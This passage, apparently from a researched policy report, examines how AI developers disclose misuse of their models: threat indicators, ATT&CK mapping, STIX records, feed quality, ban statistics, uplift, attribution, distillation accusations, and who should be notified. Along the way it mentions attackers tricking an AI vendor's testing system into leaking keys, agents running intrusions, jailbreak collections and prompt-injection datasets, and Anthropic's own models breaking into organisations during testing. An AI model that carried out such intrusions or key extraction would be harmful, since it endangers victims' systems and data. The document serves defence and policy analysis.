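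Longer instructions that an operator reuses are easier to recognise. The French agency behind about 70 fake news sites always asked Claude for the same output structure, exact character limits and three to four internal links per article. Another developer could search its own logs for that combination. Companies that run their own chatbots could also use prompt indicators if they keep the prompts, but dogesec, which makes threat intelligence software, notes that few organisations record prompts as carefully as other security data.

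These are all indicators of people misusing a model. Attacks on AI systems have their own indicators, such as the hashes of malicious model files on Hugging Face. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on these attack indicators and found few documented cases. They suggest fingerprints that would still match after small changes to a model, but leave designing and testing AI-specific indicators to future research.

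### What ATT&CK could not describe

A developer can also describe misuse in terms that other security teams already use. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) did this for the 832 accounts in Anthropic's year-long study of cyber misuse. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised each one's activity, and matched the techniques used to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 ATT&CK tactics (attackers' broad goals, such as gaining access or avoiding detection).

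The most common use was writing malware (560 accounts, or 67%). About 65% used Claude to disguise files or code, and about 55% used it to weaken security software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a network.

These figures help defenders set priorities more than they help them detect attackers. The most common behaviour in the data is writing malware, which attackers do on their own computers, where only the AI developer could have observed it. Network teams can watch for lateral movement, but ATT&CK already includes that advice.

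Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Security teams often multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Anthropic added them so that someone who had built working malware would score above zero even if nobody had found a victim. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 34% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also count each account as one actor, although some groups run many accounts.

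GTG-1002 scored 100 for risk, but several low-risk accounts used more techniques. It used 30, and the median was 16. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). Guru and colleagues argue that GTG-1002 stood out because it had an AI agent link the techniques together and decide what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for this. An intruder's login to another machine over SSH, a common remote login method, gets the same ATT&CK code whether a person or an AI agent chose to do it.

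The score of 100 isn't independent evidence for this argument, because Anthropic designed the score and included the model's contribution in it. But ATT&CK does have a gap that matters for Easterly's questions about how the agents worked. A developer could fill in every relevant ATT&CK code and still leave out what was new about the attack. When Guru and colleagues published in June 2026, they were talking to MITRE about adding categories for autonomous behaviour. Until those exist, a developer needs to describe that behaviour in prose, including how fast the agent worked and which decisions people made.

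### Machine-readable formats

Security teams can receive thousands of indicators a month, so they want software to read them. STIX is a standard format for threat information, and TAXII is a protocol for sending STIX records between organisations. MISP is an open-source platform with its own format. Many teams use it to store and compare indicators and to exchange them with partners.

This is an invented STIX record for a phishing site:

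```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f1c2a9e-5b7d-4c8a-9e21-6d0f4b8a7c13",
  "created": "2026-11-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Fake email login page",
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'mail-portal.example']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-10-28T00:00:00.000Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-11-27T00:00:00.000Z",
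  "confidence": 80
}
```

The "pattern" line specifies what a security product should look for. The two "valid" dates mark when it should start and stop looking, and "confidence" is how sure the sender is, out of 100. Further records can link the indicator to a group or an ATT&CK technique. If a developer instead publishes the domain on a web page, people can read it, but somebody has to copy it into a security product and usually has to guess when it expires.

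Prompts don't fit the STIX standard well. According to dogesec, STIX has no built-in type for them, and the same text can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Dogesec proposes a custom record for the prompt's text and a separate indicator for what an analyst thinks the user intended, so the analyst can revise that judgment without altering the evidence. The indicator can link to a technique in MITRE's ATLAS.

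The sample indicator from dogesec matches only one exact sentence, so an attacker could avoid it by changing a word. That puts it next to file hashes at the bottom of Bianco's pyramid. Roccia's NOVA rules can match on meaning, so they should be harder to avoid, but they will probably raise more false alarms.

### How good shared indicators are

The threat feeds that security teams already use overlap little, which raises doubts about their quality. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious IP addresses over almost eight months. Among feeds covering the same type of threat, 73% of addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that try to guess passwords and over 97% for the other four types, including malware and spam.

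Many feeds also contained obvious mistakes. Thirty-three of the 47 listed at least one address that no network was using at the time. Some feeds may include such addresses on purpose, but Li and colleagues also found 21 feeds with addresses belonging to popular websites. One paid malware feed had almost 3,500 addresses from content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same machines, so a company that blocked them all would have cut its staff off from legitimate sites. AI developers could easily make this mistake, because attackers rent servers from the same cloud companies as everyone else. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched Android apps used ten machines on Amazon's cloud. Reports should list such addresses with a date and a warning that somebody else may now be using them.

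Expensive feeds overlap just as little. The top commercial services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared data from two leading vendors on 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.8% of the IP addresses for a group appeared in both feeds, as did 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one typically did so more than a month after the other, although this comparison covered only 44 indicators.

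Nobody has a complete list of what the attackers used, so the studies can't measure how much each feed missed. But if two specialist companies can follow the same group and find almost entirely different indicators, each is probably seeing a small part of the group's activity. An AI developer's indicators are therefore likely to be new to most recipients, even when the group is well known. For the same reason, a company that searches for every published indicator and finds nothing can't conclude that it is safe.

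Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. These professionals cared less about a feed's coverage than about how much of their analysts' time it took, and they liked small, well-chosen feeds with few false alarms. For some, the written reports and being able to ask the vendor questions mattered more than the indicators. One person at an oil and gas company often heard about threats earlier from others in the industry than from paid vendors. A developer may help these people more by publishing a few indicators and explaining each one than by publishing a very long list.

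The study also found that most vendors publish a few of their reports for free as marketing and leave out the indicators that paying customers receive. Anthropic's 2025 decision in the GTG-1002 case was close to this normal commercial practice, except that it used a sharing agreement instead of a subscription. Its critics were comparing it with companies that share more for free.

Collections of prompts also seem to have quality problems. Krawczyk and colleagues cite the security company HiddenLayer's evaluation of 11 public datasets on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model reads. HiddenLayer recommended four, advised caution with two and rejected five, mostly because the labels were missing or unreliable or the examples were too narrow. A tool trained on such a dataset could easily flag harmless prompts or miss malicious ones. Developers could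 provide much better examples from the confirmed cases in their logs, though they would have to remove personal details and anything that helps others get past their safeguards.

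## What a report must show to be believed

A network team can test an indicator by searching its own logs for it. But people also read threat reports to judge how large a threat is, and they can't learn that from a search. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of a government that could require more safeguards on a model if usage logs and forensic evidence showed that it had given attackers significant help in many attacks. That decision depends on how often attackers use the model and how much it helps them. The essay warns that developers share such findings only when it suits them.

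### Case studies cannot give a rate

Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report aren't typical, yet it draws trends from them. It writes that AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the report, and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) repeated the claim. The share could be quite different among all the operations Anthropic disrupted. The cases are good evidence of what is possible. One French-speaking hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations, which shows that a single person can run such a campaign, but not how many people are doing so.

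A developer could publish ten cases every year whether misuse was rising or falling. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Published case studies | 10 | 10 |
| Active accounts | 10 million | 20 million |
| Accounts reviewed | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Accounts banned for misuse | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong bans among these | 50 | 400 |
| Correct bans per million active accounts | 95 | 80 |

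In the second year, the developer reviewed four times as many accounts and banned twice as many, but the share of bans that were wrong rose from 5% to 20%. Relative to the number of users, it caught slightly less misuse than before. Yet it could truthfully announce that bans had doubled, and many readers would conclude that misuse had doubled too.

These totals still leave out the misuse the developer missed. To estimate that, the developer would have to check accounts at random, including ones that had raised no suspicion. Suppose it checked 10,000 accounts in the second year and found five misusing the model. The best estimate would be 500 per million, or 10,000 accounts across the whole service, about six times as many as it correctly banned. With only five cases, the plausible range is wide, roughly 160 to 1,170 per million. Random checks also intrude on thousands of innocent users, so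 a developer might reasonably do them rarely and automate most of the work.

Anthropic came closest to this in its section on biology. It searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search covers a fixed period and includes harmless results, it gives policymakers information that the five biology case studies can't. It would be more useful if Anthropic had said how many of the 35 efforts it found concerning and how many accounts it had searched. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts also has a clear total, but the company chose accounts with enough detail to analyse.

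Developers have little reason to publish the number of mistaken bans, and successful appeals would give only a rough count because many people never appeal. But without some figure, nobody can tell whether a rise in bans reflects better detection or more mistakes.

### How much difference the model made

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It doesn't define those terms, but its cases suggest what it means. One intruder went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours (speed). Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours (scale). Depth seems to include specialist work, as when a group in Changsha, China, used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product.

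All of these figures describe attacks that used the model. An estimate of uplift also needs a comparison:

*uplift = harm done with the model − harm the same actor would have done without it*

Nobody can directly observe how the same attackers would have performed without AI. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for attacks without AI. Three hours is a large improvement if similar crews used to take three days, but a small one if they used to take four hours. The ShinyHunters extortion group would be a good test because it was already known for large data thefts. A security company could compare recent break-ins by the group's affiliates with older ones, allowing for changes in targets and members.

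The right comparison also depends on who is asking. A government that wants to know how AI has changed crime should compare an attack with one that used no AI. A developer deciding whether to tighten its safeguards should compare its model with the next best one the attacker could get. Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab also known as Z.ai, gave up on extracting cyber skills from Claude Fable because of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu, but much less than losing access to every American model would have.

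An influence operation can reach many people even when AI adds little to its capabilities. Anthropic put the Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four of the six-step Breakout Scale, largely because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. The Wagner Group had set up that station in 2017, so it could have broadcast propaganda without Claude. By contrast, LKM Company's fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Claude probably multiplied LKM's output while adding very little harm.

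Developers should report failures because readers who see only successful attacks will overestimate uplift. In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, put the intruders' success rate in the 2025 espionage case at roughly 10 to 17%. He thought this could mean either that the defences worked or that the AI-driven approach had serious limits. In a Yemeni case, a cell used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software, but its test of a guided rocket seems to have failed, according to The Next Web. Readers need to know about the test, even though the software may not have been the cause.

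Anthropic notes that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money, and that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. The share of the work done by AI is therefore a poor measure of danger. A report would be more informative if it listed the points where people stepped in and explained whether the attack would have stalled otherwise.

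### Who did it, and how sure the developer is

Developers express confidence in words that readers can interpret very differently. US intelligence agencies share a standard in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Their analysts separately state their confidence in the underlying evidence. OpenAI often uses "likely" and "very likely", while Anthropic tends to use "high confidence" or "low confidence". Either company could make its attributions clearer by publishing the scale it uses.

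A report should usually state its confidence in each finding separately, because a developer may be nearly certain which accounts belong together, fairly sure who runs them, and unsure who is paying. Anthropic did this well with LKM Company. It traced the fake news sites to the agency and saw signs that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. But it said it couldn't confirm who the clients were and had found no evidence that a government directed the work.

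Anthropic also argues that an attack's sophistication is now weak evidence of who is responsible, since a lone criminal with AI can work like a state agency. If so, developers need to show other evidence, and some of it is safe to publish. For example, the LKM sites shared hosting, and the agency behind them registered their domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Outsiders can check at least part of that in public records.

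Evidence from the logs is harder to show because it may reveal a victim's data, an informant or a detection method that attackers would then avoid. The developer can still describe the kind of evidence it has. In the Changsha case, Anthropic said that two of the operators were undergraduates, and that one had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. These details help readers see why Anthropic thinks the group had professional ambitions, without naming either student. But they also cast suspicion on two companies because of an internship and a job interview.

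When even a description of the evidence would reveal too much, a developer could let an outside reviewer read the logs in confidence and publish the reviewer's opinion. That would have helped in the 2025 espionage case, where SC Media's columnist complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the attackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Even when a developer knows who a user is, it may not know what they intended, and its report should say so. One of Anthropic's biology cases involved a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus at a military institute. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Jacob Klein told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Without that statement, readers might have assumed from the military setting that someone did.

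### Confirmation from outside

Victims, governments and independent researchers can confirm different parts of a report. A victim can confirm that somebody broke in and what they took, but usually can't see what the intruder asked an AI model to do. Microsoft's report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, which it called CaptiveCrunch, supports Anthropic's description of the method but not its claim that Claude helped.

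Security companies sometimes find direct evidence of AI's role. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and permissions the attacker had given Claude Code. Check Point Research monitored the servers behind the VoidLink malware and reconstructed from internal documents how its developer had used AI. Such evidence is especially valuable because it doesn't come from the company whose model the attacker used.

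Readers should also check whether two sources are independent of each other. In the Central African case, Anthropic says that reporting by INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner "independently confirmed" who was involved, but Anthropic had started its investigation because of a tip from the same people. Their reporting still adds weight, though Anthropic knew what they thought before it looked at the account.

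Confirmation can take months, because victims may want to finish their own investigations before they comment and governments are cautious about accusing other states. A developer that publishes early should therefore update its report, including when outside evidence contradicts it.

### Marketing that may still be useful

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, a post from the research and advisory company Forrester, argues that defenders should use developers' threat reports, which some security professionals dismiss as marketing. Forrester agrees that the reports are partly marketing. Many businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they don't trust it, and the reports reassure them that the developer detected the misuse, stopped it and improved its safeguards. But in Forrester's view, only the developers can see this activity, and a security team that ignores the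 reports will miss real changes in how attackers work. Forrester also thinks developers deserve some credit for reporting misuse, since security vendors rarely admit to their own breaches unless forced to.

This is a good reply when the question is whether attackers do something at all. It is weaker on the size of the threat, because a company's commercial motives can influence which cases it picks and how alarming it makes them sound. Readers can have a motive too. Forrester suggests using the reports as "ammo" when asking a board for more budget, which gives a security manager little reason to question a frightening report.

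Admissions that embarrass the developer are easier to believe, though even these can help it argue for a policy. Anthropic wrote that its biological safety classifier largely didn't interfere with the work in two of its biology cases. Anthropic then used those cases to argue that developers should offer their strongest biology capabilities only to users they have vetted.

### The distillation cases

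The marketing objection matters most when a developer accuses its competitors, for example of illicit distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a lab does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission, typically through fake accounts.

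In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of this and urged "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and policymakers (Fortune, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI, according to Tom's Hardware. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that Anthropic wanted the government's help with something existing export controls didn't cover. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Government protection from cheap copies would have made them more attractive, although admitting that rivals could copy its models so easily might have put some investors off.

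In September, Anthropic made accusations against seven Chinese labs. The daily averages in the table assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day | In the US agencies' September advisory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Yes |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Yes |
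| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Yes |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Yes |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | No |
| MiniMax | no figure | | | Yes |
| SenseTime | no figure | | | No |

The totals are misleading because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. It is also unclear how many exchanges the labs used for training, because Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its answers, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. Anthropic gives a more precise figure for Zhipu. Over ten days in June, 770,609 of Zhipu's more than 3 million exchanges passed through the pipeline that extracted and cleaned Claude's reasoning.

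The Alibaba figures also changed. In June, Anthropic told senators about nearly 29 million exchanges from 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure is five times as high for an overlapping period. Alibaba's traffic may have grown quickly (Anthropic recorded a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day), or Anthropic may have linked more traffic to Alibaba later. Anthropic's account of the campaign doesn't reconcile the two figures.

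Anthropic attributes the campaigns to specific labs with high confidence, but the evidence it describes is uneven. It says that Alibaba used the material to train three versions of its Qwen model, something Claude's logs wouldn't normally show. Alibaba was using Claude to help build its training systems, so its requests may have revealed this, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows. The case against MiniMax looks weaker. Anthropic says MiniMax secretly owns a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that the reseller exists to collect training data. But a reseller in a country where those models are unavailable could choose them because customers want them.

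The accused labs have given outsiders little to weigh against this. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The Chinese government has said more. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September it called the American accusations groundless and said that US companies had distilled Chinese models too (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign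 ministry responded to Anthropic's report by saying that it opposed distorting the facts to smear China (Now財經, *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*, 2026).

These replies mostly defend distillation as a technique, which Anthropic also accepts as legitimate, and they don't address the thousands of fake accounts. The charge of double standards is stronger, because Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. That makes Anthropic a less sympathetic accuser, but it doesn't affect whether the logs are accurate.

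#### What the joint advisory confirmed

Two days before Anthropic's September report, three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies named five of the seven labs in Anthropic's report, as well as StepFun. Like Anthropic, they described the use of proxy resellers and efforts to extract models' reasoning. They listed OpenAI, Google and xAI models among the targets. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

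The advisory supports Anthropic's general claim much better than it supports Anthropic's figures. It gives the scale only as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process). Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the advisory "provided no evidence". The advisory does give specifics, such as which models each company used and for what, but readers can't check most of them or tell how much the agencies learned from the developers. If the agencies relied mainly on Anthropic's logs for their findings about Claude, they were partly repeating Anthropic's claim.

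Some details that outsiders can check are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out, so the agencies either got the dates wrong or meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on for free. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's report says Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus models, at least in the ten days it examined, and attributes the attempt on Fable it describes to Zhipu.

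Other companies have reported similar activity. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google found similar attempts against Gemini. Because these companies hold separate logs, their agreement is some evidence, although they compete with the Chinese labs. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that American developers face lawsuits over their own training data.

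The evidence makes it likely that several Chinese labs distilled Claude on a large scale without permission, but how much they took and how much it improved their models are far less certain. Policymakers may not wait for better evidence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted an analyst who said that such beliefs were shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

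Better evidence probably exists. Many of the conversations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi fed into Claude came from users of independent routing services, which pass requests to whichever model a customer chooses. If those services kept records, a reviewer could check whether requests sent to a Chinese model also appeared in Anthropic's logs. Neither Anthropic nor the labs it accuses would control those records.

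## Who should receive a disclosure

A developer has to divide up what it knows about a case so that each recipient gets the part it needs. A bank doesn't need to know which AI model a thief used in order to cancel a stolen card, and another AI developer can ban the thief without knowing whose card it was. Sending both of them the whole case file would spread the victim's data further than necessary and make it harder for each to find its own part quickly.

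| Recipient | What it can do | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims and intended targets | Shut intruders out, replace credentials, check what they took | How the intruders got in, when, what they reached and which credentials they hold | The attacker's name, other victims' names |
| Other AI developers | Search their own logs, ban accounts, adjust safeguards | How the accounts signed up, paid, connected and used the model | Victims' names and stolen data |
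| Platforms, hosts and payment firms | Close accounts, suspend servers, cancel cards | The accounts, servers or cards involved, with dates | Most of the conversations with the model |
| National response teams and ISACs | Find and warn victims, alert a whole industry | Targets, indicators, methods and advice on what to do | The attackers' full conversations with the model |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Identify and arrest people, seize servers, protect someone in danger | Evidence of identity, preserved records, a statement of urgency | Data about users who aren't involved |
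| Researchers and the public | Check the developer's claims, study trends, protect themselves | Methods, scale, failures and the developer's confidence | Anything that identifies a victim |

### Victims and intended targets

Two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are a good test of victim notification. In the first, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group (GTG-50014) broke into companies, stole data and demanded money not to publish it. They also stole API keys and used them to run further attacks. Anthropic says all of these keys came from its own customers' environments. It therefore had an account, and presumably a billing contact, for each customer whose keys were stolen.

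Revoking a stolen key is quick, but the developer should also notify the customer that owns it. The customer's product may stop working when the key is revoked, and the thieves may hold other credentials. In several of these break-ins, the affiliates took the keys from the customers' software suppliers, so a customer that searched its own network might have found nothing. The notice should identify the stolen key, when the thieves began using it, and, if the developer knows, which supplier lost it. The developer should also warn the supplier, which may hold other customers' keys.

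The organisations that the affiliates attacked with stolen keys, including a French retail chain and a nonprofit, are harder to reach because they may have no relationship with an AI developer. Yet the developer may know more about the break-ins than the victims do, because AI agents carried out much of each attack and the developer's logs can contain the commands the agents ran.

The number of victims can also grow quickly. The affiliates used one software provider to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and in another break-in they took data from thousands of organisations, more than any developer could phone. The software provider has the customer list, but a company facing an extortion demand has reasons to keep quiet. It would be sensible for the developer to tell the provider first, directly contact any customers whose stolen credentials still work, and ask national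 response teams to help with the rest. The airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records is better placed than Anthropic to contact its passengers.

Anthropic says it "engaged government authorities, industry partners, and victims" in this case. It doesn't say how many victims it reached or how much it told them.

The second case is GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that had broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data. It then got an AI vendor's automated testing system to reveal the vendor's keys to several providers' models, and went on to attack about thirty AI companies in about four days. According to Anthropic, the group found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes. A warning after the first attack could have helped most of the other companies, but only if the developer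 had noticed the attack in time and already knew whom to call.

Anthropic's account of this case doesn't mention warning any of the thirty companies, or say how many the group got into. In its introduction to the cyber cases, Anthropic says it shared intelligence in each one with "authorities and industry partners where appropriate". Some of the thirty may be among those partners, but a small start-up is less likely to be one. The providers whose keys the vendor lost also needed to know, since they could revoke the keys themselves.

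A warning should contain enough detail for the victim to avoid making things worse. The French-speaking hacktivist in the same report tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. If that victim had heard only that someone was in its systems, it might have restored the backups straight away. The warning would have needed to mention the tampering, but not who the hacktivist was.

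Victims also have to believe the warning. The ShinyHunters affiliates phoned employees and tricked them into giving access, so a stranger calling about stolen credentials would have sounded like another attacker. Developers should use a company's published security contact where there is one, or ask a national response team to vouch for them. Even then, the warning may not get through. Anthropic reached only two of the three organisations that its own models broke into during testing.

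Deciding whether to warn intended targets is harder, because many plans are never carried out. Anthropic found that the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 was planning, scouting or carrying out operations against more than 20 organisations. A short message telling an organisation that the group is interested in it and favours a particular kind of phishing has little downside, even if no attack follows. The warning itself may be riskier for private individuals. If a developer emails a dissident whose account the police already monitor, the police learn what the developer knows. A human rights group that already has a safe way to reach the person would usually be a better messenger.

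### Other developers and the Frontier Model Forum

The main formal channel between developers is the agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it is limited to members and to major risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before the agreement, the forum had piloted briefings on OpenAI's threat reports and on jailbreaks Anthropic had published, and had helped notify researchers at the other companies.

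Anything that members share must belong to one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them. Members can share information about suspected attackers, their methods and cyber indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, hacking or acting autonomously.

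The agreement also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, conducting safety research, writing internal safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. Most come with a condition such as "for safety and security purposes only". For instance, a member can use jailbreaks shared by another member as training data to close a safety gap, but can't use them to make its model better at coding.

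Warning a victim and informing the police are not on the list. The developer that found the case can still do both, but another member that recognises a victim in the shared material would probably have to ask first. That could waste time in a case like GTG-50020.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies. But it doesn't report how many items members shared, how many members contributed, or how many accounts were banned as a result, so outsiders can't tell how active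 the exchange is.

The agreement's definition of a threat covers attacks on AI models better than attacks that use them. GTG-50020's attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model fits easily. The ShinyHunters affiliates' use of stolen keys probably fits too, because it was unauthorised access. A romance scam run by paying customers doesn't fit, and neither does most propaganda. The tip from OpenAI that led Anthropic to the fake grassroots campaign in Kenya seems to fall outside all three categories, so the companies presumably have other ways to pass on such leads.

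The Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together the teams who work on these risks and gives them information they can act on. That is a good reason to keep scams out of a channel for biological weapons, but developers still need a channel for scams because scammers also move between models.

Developers outside the forum, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese labs, are not part of the agreement. In February the forum planned a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this and exploring how to share with governments. The Chinese labs will be the hardest to include, since Anthropic accuses several of them of copying its models. A developer could still send one of them a narrow lead, such as a domain used in a scam, without revealing how it detects misuse.

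### Platforms, hosts and payment firms

Companies that supplied other services to the attackers can often take action that the AI developer can't. The case of the ShinyHunters affiliates shows how many such companies can be involved. One affiliate rented Amazon servers, collected stolen credentials in a Telegram group and sold stolen card records through a shop whose web address imitated that of the French national police. Another attacker claimed that two companies it had broken into and extorted had paid it bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 through the platform HackerOne.

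Amazon could suspend the servers and preserve copies, Telegram could close the group, and the domain's registrar could take it down. Card issuers could replace the cards. HackerOne could hold back further payments and check which flaw reports the attacker had read, since Anthropic says the attacker appeared to copy them to prepare for attacks. These companies need account names, server addresses or card numbers, with dates, but not the attacker's conversations with Claude, except perhaps a short extract to justify closing an account.

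Disclosure to banks and payment firms is especially important in scam cases, because they may be able to stop a transfer before the victim loses the money. If police are already investigating, the developer should ask them before telling the hosting provider, because closing a server or account can alert the attackers and destroy evidence.

### National response teams and industry bodies

A national cyber response team, such as CISA in the United States, can find the right person at a company that an AI developer has never dealt with. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) can warn every bank or hospital among its members at once. Both need the indicators and methods, as well as guidance on what defenders should do about them.

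SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that a significant share of US local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. These governments are also taking on more of their own defence after changes in federal support for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves them. An office of three people can't do much with a list of 500 IP addresses, but it can restrict a risky login method if someone explains how.

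An attack on companies in several countries may involve several national teams, and a developer that deals only with its own government depends on that government to pass the warning on. In the United States, it isn't fully clear which part of the government would lead. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House's AI task force didn't include CISA, and that experts thought it could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without it. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such reports would give the government victims' accounts of attacks that developers see only through their logs.

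#### An ISAC for AI

The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that this version focuses on industries that use AI and leaves out the companies that build the most advanced models. Their version would include five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four cloud providers, and US security and intelligence agencies. Agencies would tell companies who was behind an attack and warn them about ongoing operations, and companies would report incidents and new attack methods.

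Banerjee and Aarne designed this proposal to stop attackers from tampering with AI models, but it could also cover misuse cases. They point out that the Frontier Model Forum lacks government participation and the legal protection (discussed in a later section) that companies need to share sensitive information. Their version would also include xAI, but it would still leave out foreign developers, and some companies might be reluctant to tell intelligence agencies much about their users.

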